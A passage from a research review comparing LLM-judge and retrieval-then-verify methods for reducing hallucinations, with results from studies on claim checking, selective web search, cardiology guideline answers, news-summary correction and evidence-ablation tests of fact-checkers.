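A larger judge, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, did worse, with 156 claims right. This was mainly because it answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller model. For example, it gave that answer to the claim that two named men had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage described the crime and the sentence without naming the men. That answer arguably followed the prompt. The researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model, and they ran every model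 in a compressed form with its reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for larger models in general.

The choice of auditor affected the outcome more than the choice of proposers. Two hearings with the same auditor had the same outcome on 85–95% of claims, compared with 72–75% for hearings with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes. The auditor is in effect a second judge that sees one quotation at a time, so its strictness determines how often the hearing reaches a verdict.

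These results don't show whether fixing the evidence improves accuracy, because every procedure used a fixed packet. But it may make a complicated procedure more reliable. In earlier runs where the hearing could search archived web pages, it needed 12 to 13 model calls per claim and failed to finish on 8 to 11% of claims. With fixed packets, it needed fewer than four calls per claim and failed on at most 1%. The claims were different, though, and tidy notes written by people are easier to handle than web pages.

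### A judge that can only accept or reject

*RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the model much further. Its system is for services such as banks and clinics, where a person must approve every answer in advance. It stores approved question-and-answer pairs, retrieves the pair closest to the user's question, and uses language models to judge whether it fits. If it does, the user gets the stored answer word for word. If not, the user gets a fallback such as "I don't know".

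The model writes nothing that the user sees, so it can't invent a statement. It can still accept an answer to a different question, an error the researchers call judgment hallucination. They measure it as the share of unsuitable answers that the system accepts. The test used 10,020 stored question-answer pairs and simulated queries that either matched a stored question or asked a different question on the same topic.

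| Judge | Accuracy | Unsuitable answers accepted | F1 for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five small open models | 55.5% | 50.6% | 0.552 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 0.602 |
| Majority vote of the five | 60.2% | 49.2% | 0.611 |
| Debate among the models | 59.7% | 1.1% | 0.135 |
| Trained combination of the five | 70.7% | 13.9% | 0.634 |

In the debate, the models explain their judgments and another model draws a conclusion from them. The debate almost eliminated hallucination, but only by rejecting nearly every answer. Its precision of 0.838 and F1 of 0.135 imply that it accepted only about 7% of the suitable answers, so a bank that used it would rarely give an answer.

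This problem doesn't show up in accuracy scores. Judging from the published scores, the retrieved answer was suitable for about 43% of the test queries, so a system that rejected everything would have been right about 57% of the time, which is better than GPT-5 and not much worse than the debate. Anyone who reports a low hallucination rate for a staged system should therefore also report how many good answers it withheld.

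The trained combination uses the user's question to estimate how reliable each of the five models is likely to be, and weights their votes accordingly. It did best overall, but it learned from tens of thousands of labelled queries. With a tenth of the training data, its accuracy was 56.5%, below that of a simple majority vote. It also accepted about one in seven unsuitable answers.

The passages in the prompt affect even a judge limited to yes-or-no answers. When Hong and colleagues added supporting documents to the prompt, four of the five models became more accurate, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, but Qwen2.5-7B became 2.8 points less accurate. The approach is also of little use for open-ended comparisons, because someone would have to store an approved answer for every combination of companies and years.

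### Searching only when the judge is unsure

Another way to limit the influence of passages is to retrieve them only when the model needs them. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply this to judges that decide whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. The judge first gives a verdict from memory. If p is the probability it assigns to "true", its uncertainty is

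U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when the judge is certain and highest when p is one half. If U is below a threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, shows the judge the top three results, and asks again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if it isn't.

This method gets the first verdict before any passage can affect it, unlike Context-Driven Decomposition. The second verdict is an ordinary one-step judgment, because the judge reads the results and decides in the same call.

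The system sets both thresholds using questions with known answers. It chooses the pair that lets the judge rule on as many cases as possible while keeping the estimated error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. The estimate is an upper bound that should hold 95% of the time. The proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance, while the system picks the best of many pairs. Even so, the average error rate stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set.

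The table shows how many answers an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge could rule on within a 20% error limit, first from memory alone and then with the option to search.

| Question set | Judging answers from Qwen3-8B | Judging answers from Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% → 100% | 82% → 99% |
| Natural Questions | 7% → 82% | 22% → 47% |
| PopQA | 3% → 100% | 8% → 48% |
| HotpotQA | 5% → 74% | 27% → 47% |

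The gains are large, but they are measured against a judge that never searches. Given search results for every question, this judge assessed Qwen3-8B's answers correctly 84% of the time on TriviaQA and 88% on PopQA. A system that always searched would therefore have met the 20% limit on those sets without abstaining, so the benefit of selective searching there is mostly fewer searches. The larger Qwen3-14B settled 45% of the TriviaQA cases from memory, while the 4-billion-parameter version settled only 9%.

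A limit of 20% is also high for a fact-checker. With a limit of 5%, no judge could rule on more than 21% of the answers in any set, and most could rule on almost none. The judges were small models, and a stronger one could probably rule on more.

Searching made the judge less certain in 14–29% of cases. The second threshold lets the system abstain when the results leave the judge uncertain, but it doesn't protect against a false page that makes the judge confident.

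Web results change over time, so Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two question sets about three months later. Fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but the old thresholds still kept the error rate below the limit. Developers may therefore not need to reset the thresholds every time the index changes, at least while the quality of the results stays about the same.

The routing can fail when a model has high confidence in an outdated answer. A judge trained before Enrique Lores took over at PayPal could assign high confidence to the answer that Alex Chriss runs the company. It would then accept that answer at the first threshold and skip the search it needs. The four question sets consist mostly of long-settled facts, so the measured error rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen with current events.

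## Systems that answer first and check afterwards

The judges that Badshah and colleagues tested gave a verdict from memory before they saw any search results. Other systems apply this order to a whole answer:

1. A model drafts an answer from memory, with no passages.
2. A model splits the draft into claims that each state one fact.
3. The system searches for passages about each claim.
4. A checker, in a separate call, reads one claim with its passages and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable.
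5. A model rewrites the refuted claims, and the system may check the new version.

Chain-of-Verification follows the same order without the search.

### What the draft gains and loses

The draft depends only on the question, so no false passage or distractor can affect it. Passages first affect the result at step 4, where each one can change the verdict on a single claim but not the reasoning behind the whole answer. People can also trace every change to a claim, a verdict and a passage. But the checker still reads and judges passages in one call, so each check is a small one-step judgement with the usual weaknesses of that approach.

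The drawback is that the model writes its draft without the information a search could supply. If the facts have changed since training, the draft starts out wrong and the later steps have to repair it. They can't repair an omission, because a draft that leaves out a new treatment contains no claim about it to check. An error in the draft can also distort the search. If the draft says that Alex Chriss runs PayPal, a search for that claim may well return the outdated article that names Chriss, and the checker will then mark the claim as supported. Comparisons are also awkward to check, because a claim such as "Cedar made more than Alder" depends on two figures that may be in different documents.

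Few studies compare the two orders directly. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that cite sources while writing with methods that draft first and add citations afterwards. Human raters found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of the draft-first answers and 69% of the answers cited during writing. The methods also differed in other ways, and adding a citation doesn't correct a false claim, so this is weak evidence for drafting first.

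### Checking answers about cardiology

The most detailed audit of the full procedure comes from Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not hedge. The much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and checked each one against five passages, skipping claims about the individual patient, which a guideline can't confirm. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds.

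Each draft and its list of claims went through four versions of the search, so differences in the first-round verdicts come from the retrieval, apart from some randomness in the checker. The researchers ran the whole experiment three times and audited all 606 first-round refutations by hand, and a practising physician confirmed the real errors. Many refutations concerned the same mistake, which left 59 distinct errors.

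| How the search divided and filtered the guidelines | Claims refuted | Refutations that were real errors | Distinct errors caught, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger passages, such as whole tables | 141 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Smaller passages, such as single recommendations | 154 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Smaller passages, correct guideline only | 157 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Smaller passages, correct guideline and section only | 154 | 50.6% | 47 |

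About half of the 606 refutations were mistaken or debatable. In 235 of them, the checker refuted a claim that agreed with the guideline. In another 87, the claim followed a different source or a different edition of the guideline.

Filtering by section worked best, but the filter used the section from which the researchers had written the question. A deployed system would have to guess the section or ask the user.

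The last column pools the three runs. A single run caught only 36–41% of the 59 errors, which Masimov and colleagues attribute to randomness in the models. However, each run seems to have started from a new draft, and a checker can't catch an error that the draft doesn't contain, so the checker was probably more consistent than these figures suggest.

But the 59 errors include only those that at least one version of the search exposed. To estimate how many the checker had missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the sample and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims, or about 450 of 14,274, were wrong. The estimate is very uncertain (95 to 963), but the checker may well have missed more errors than the 284 instances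 it caught.

The paper's main conclusion, that the procedure cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold, looks too generous. It compares 284 wrong claims in the drafts with 32 final answers that contained an error, but those 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims in total. It also leaves out the errors that the checker accepted.

### Why so many refutations are false alarms

A checker can be right about nearly every sound claim and still produce this many false alarms, because most claims are sound. Suppose that a share π of the claims are wrong, and that the checker refutes a share r of the wrong claims and a share f of the sound ones. The share of its refutations that are real errors is then

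πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Values of about 5% for π, 40% for r and 2% for f roughly fit the cardiology results, and with these values 51% of the checker's refutations are correct. If a better model halved the number of errors in the draft, that share would fall to 34% with the same checker. So a better draft makes each correction riskier unless the checker improves too.

### How a checker's mistake spoils a sound answer

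Of the 59 errors, the rewriter fully corrected 38 (64.4%), weakened eight into more defensible statements and turned four into new errors. The other nine were unresolved or unchanged, or had mixed outcomes. But the rewriter also turned 15 sound claims into errors, about one for every 2.5 errors it fixed, and weakened 17 other sound claims.

The rewriting prompt explains much of this damage. It lists each refuted claim with the checker's one-sentence reason, and instructs the model to fix those problems and keep everything else. Suppose a guideline recommends surgery above one threshold for patients with symptoms and above a higher threshold for patients without them. The draft correctly gives the lower threshold for a patient with symptoms, but the search returns only the passage about patients without symptoms. The checker refutes the claim because the numbers differ, and the rewriter replaces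 the right threshold with the wrong one. In the next round, the checker accepts the new number because it matches the passage.

In this way, a passage that could not affect the draft can still make the final answer wrong. The stronger model first gave the right threshold, then dropped it because of the weaker model's mistake. The rewriter doesn't always follow a refutation, and in the study it kept 12 sound claims that had been refuted. The loop ended with no refuted claims in 85–95% of cases, but that figure measures only the checker's verdicts, not whether the answers were correct.

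A stronger checker would prevent some of the damage. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims with the same passages, it refuted 234 of the 284 real errors but also 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted by mistake. Correcting a claim only when both models refuted it would have raised the share of real errors among the refutations from 47% to 61%, but would have left 50 real errors in place. It would also have prevented 20 of 44 harmful corrections, because GPT-5.4 did not refute those claims.

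More rounds of checking don't necessarily help. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), five rounds of feedback from a checker lowered the accuracy of five of six models on questions about medical images. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that repeated self-correction changed a larger share of right answers to wrong than of wrong answers to right. Neither result involved retrieval, but the cardiology system has a similar loop.

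The study by Masimov and colleagues shows how checking afterwards can fail. It does not show whether checking afterwards works better than ordinary RAG, because they did not test a system that reads the guidelines before it answers.

### Correcting news summaries

Even when the checker finds a real error, the rewriter may change too much. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, had GPT-4o-mini correct news summaries with planted errors using two methods, Chain-of-Verification with a search added and RARR. Both methods write questions about a text, answer them from evidence and then revise the text. RARR's prompts include worked examples of small revisions, while the Chain-of-Verification prompts in this test had none.

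The table lists a language model's scores for the corrected summaries, from 0 to 100, first for overall quality and then for factual accuracy. The search engines supplied the short extracts shown under each result.

| Evidence | Chain-of-Verification | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 50, 45 | 65, 62 |
| Google | 56, 50 | 67, 56 |
| Bing | 49, 46 | 69, 60 |
| DuckDuckGo | 47, 42 | 60, 49 |
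| The original article | 70, 63 | 75, 67 |

Both methods did best with the original article, so finding the right evidence matters. The case for searching the web is weaker. Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction needs an external search, but RARR scored higher for factual accuracy from memory than with any of the search engines. Bing did better than memory on another measure, a separate model's estimate of the probability that RARR's summary contradicted the reference, which averaged 35% with Bing and 40% with memory.

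Using passages from full web articles lowered RARR's factual score to about 50. Irrelevant details from the articles often ended up in the rewritten summaries, so passages can influence the rewriting even though they were not used to write the original text.

Twenty-five people rated ten pairs of corrected summaries and preferred RARR's to Chain-of-Verification's, by 0.68 to 0.54 on a scale up to 1. Chain-of-Verification's rewrites tended to describe the results of its checks instead of correcting the sentence. One faulty summary said that the James Webb Space Telescope had helped "biologists" see into the distant universe. Changing "biologists" back to "astronomers" would have fixed it, but the rewrites explained at length that the telescope isn't designed for biological observations. Another rewrite said that the head of Ozy Media had been arrested, and then that there was no information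 about the arrest.

The worked examples are probably why RARR stayed closer to the original. Since both systems started with faulty summaries, the test doesn't measure how often either would damage a sound one.

### Questions with a false premise

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that answers before searching and, if needed, again afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B answers from memory, splits its answer into claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score is high enough, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it searches trusted sites, filters the results, writes a new answer from them and checks the new claims. If that answer fails, it tries the open web, and if that fails too, it returns an apology. A recurring failure was that an answer could pass every check and still be wrong if the question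 assumed something false.

Only the first answer is generated without retrieved passages. The second is generated by ordinary RAG and then checked against the same filtered passages, so the answer and the check can share an error.

A larger model compared the pipeline's answers with the ones Llama gave without search. The pipeline won most often on questions about who held a post between two dates (83.7%) and about global statistics (78.0%), and least often on general questions (50.0%). The 83.7% figure covers only 86 of the 150 questions, because the researchers ran out of searches for the rest. Across the 586 valid questions, Llama's unaided answer won 65 times, and many of the others were ties. These results support searching for specific facts that a small model is unlikely to know. They don't show what the separate stages add, because the comparison system had no search.

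About 14 of the 65 losses involved false premises. In one, the question was about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup. The pipeline found reports of Argentina's victory in 2022 and confirmed the second title, although Messi had won only one. The 2022 win really happened and is easy to support, so a checker that looks only at the answer's claims can miss the mistake in the question's count.

Haque and colleagues propose checking whether a question is answerable before searching, but they haven't tested this. It would be simpler to add the question's assumptions to the claims being checked.

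On a set of 150 questions about current events and false premises, the pipeline's hallucination rate was 15.5% among the 34 responses that made claims. The other 116 were denials with no claims to score, and including them lowered the overall rate to 3.5%.

### When the search leaves out what the checker needs

Giving the checker only selected excerpts can make it less reliable. In *HalluPeer*, a test with errors planted in peer reviews, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's verdicts and the correct labels fell from 0.26 to 0.15 under one prompt when the model read excerpts instead of the whole paper.

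The excerpts made the model flag more reviews. It caught 77% of the faulty ones instead of 61%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 64% to 55%. About half the reviews were faulty, so 55% is barely better than flagging at random. The model probably treats a statement as unsupported by the paper when it finds no support in the excerpts. With a step-by-step reasoning prompt, the correlation fell less, from 0.27 to 0.22.

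In a system that answers first, these false alarms would go straight to the rewriter. If the source is a single document of manageable length, giving the checker the whole document may be safer.

False alarms are an even bigger problem when errors are rare. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on planted errors checked 1,161 real reviews, of which 20 contained a genuine error. It found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, so 93% of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the sound reviews. A rewriter could act on flags like Opus's with much less risk.

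### When the checker answers from memory

A checker may also reach its verdict without relying on the evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked a model to judge a claim and name the sentences that justified its verdict, then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A checker that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information".

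The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept on FEVER, and a lower figure is better. Every claim in this test was either supported or refuted.

| Checker | After the first deletion | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 89% | 89% |
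| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on examples with the evidence removed | 1% | 0% |

Some of the verdicts that survived the first deletion were probably legitimate, because a document can support a claim in more than one place. That would explain why Gemini's figure fell almost to zero after further sentences were deleted. It explains less well why the untrained Llama model kept about a third of its accuracy after four rounds.

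Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem much worse. The training examples always included the evidence, so they never trained the model to answer "not enough information". It was still correct about 86% of the time after four deletions, which suggests that it was drawing on memory or clues in the claims and not just guessing.

Adding examples with the evidence removed nearly eliminated the problem and hardly changed the model's initial accuracy on FEVER (95.7%, against 96.2% with ordinary fine-tuning). But accuracy on claims about climate was 74.9% instead of 84.5%. Deng and colleagues tested small or older models, so the rates may differ for current ones.

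A checker can still rely on its memory over contradictory evidence, even when it runs in its own call with a fixed evidence packet. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, mostly small or old, to judge claims repeatedly from memory and then with evidence. Accurate evidence corrected verdicts that had been consistently wrong from memory only 25–44% of the time, while models kept consistently right verdicts against false evidence 30–72% of the time.

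This is a particular risk for systems that answer first, because the draft also comes from a model's memory. If the checker learned the same outdated threshold as the model that wrote the draft, it may accept the error even when given the correct guideline. Using a checker from a different developer might make shared errors less common, but Masimov and colleagues used OpenAI models for both drafting and checking, so they couldn't test this.
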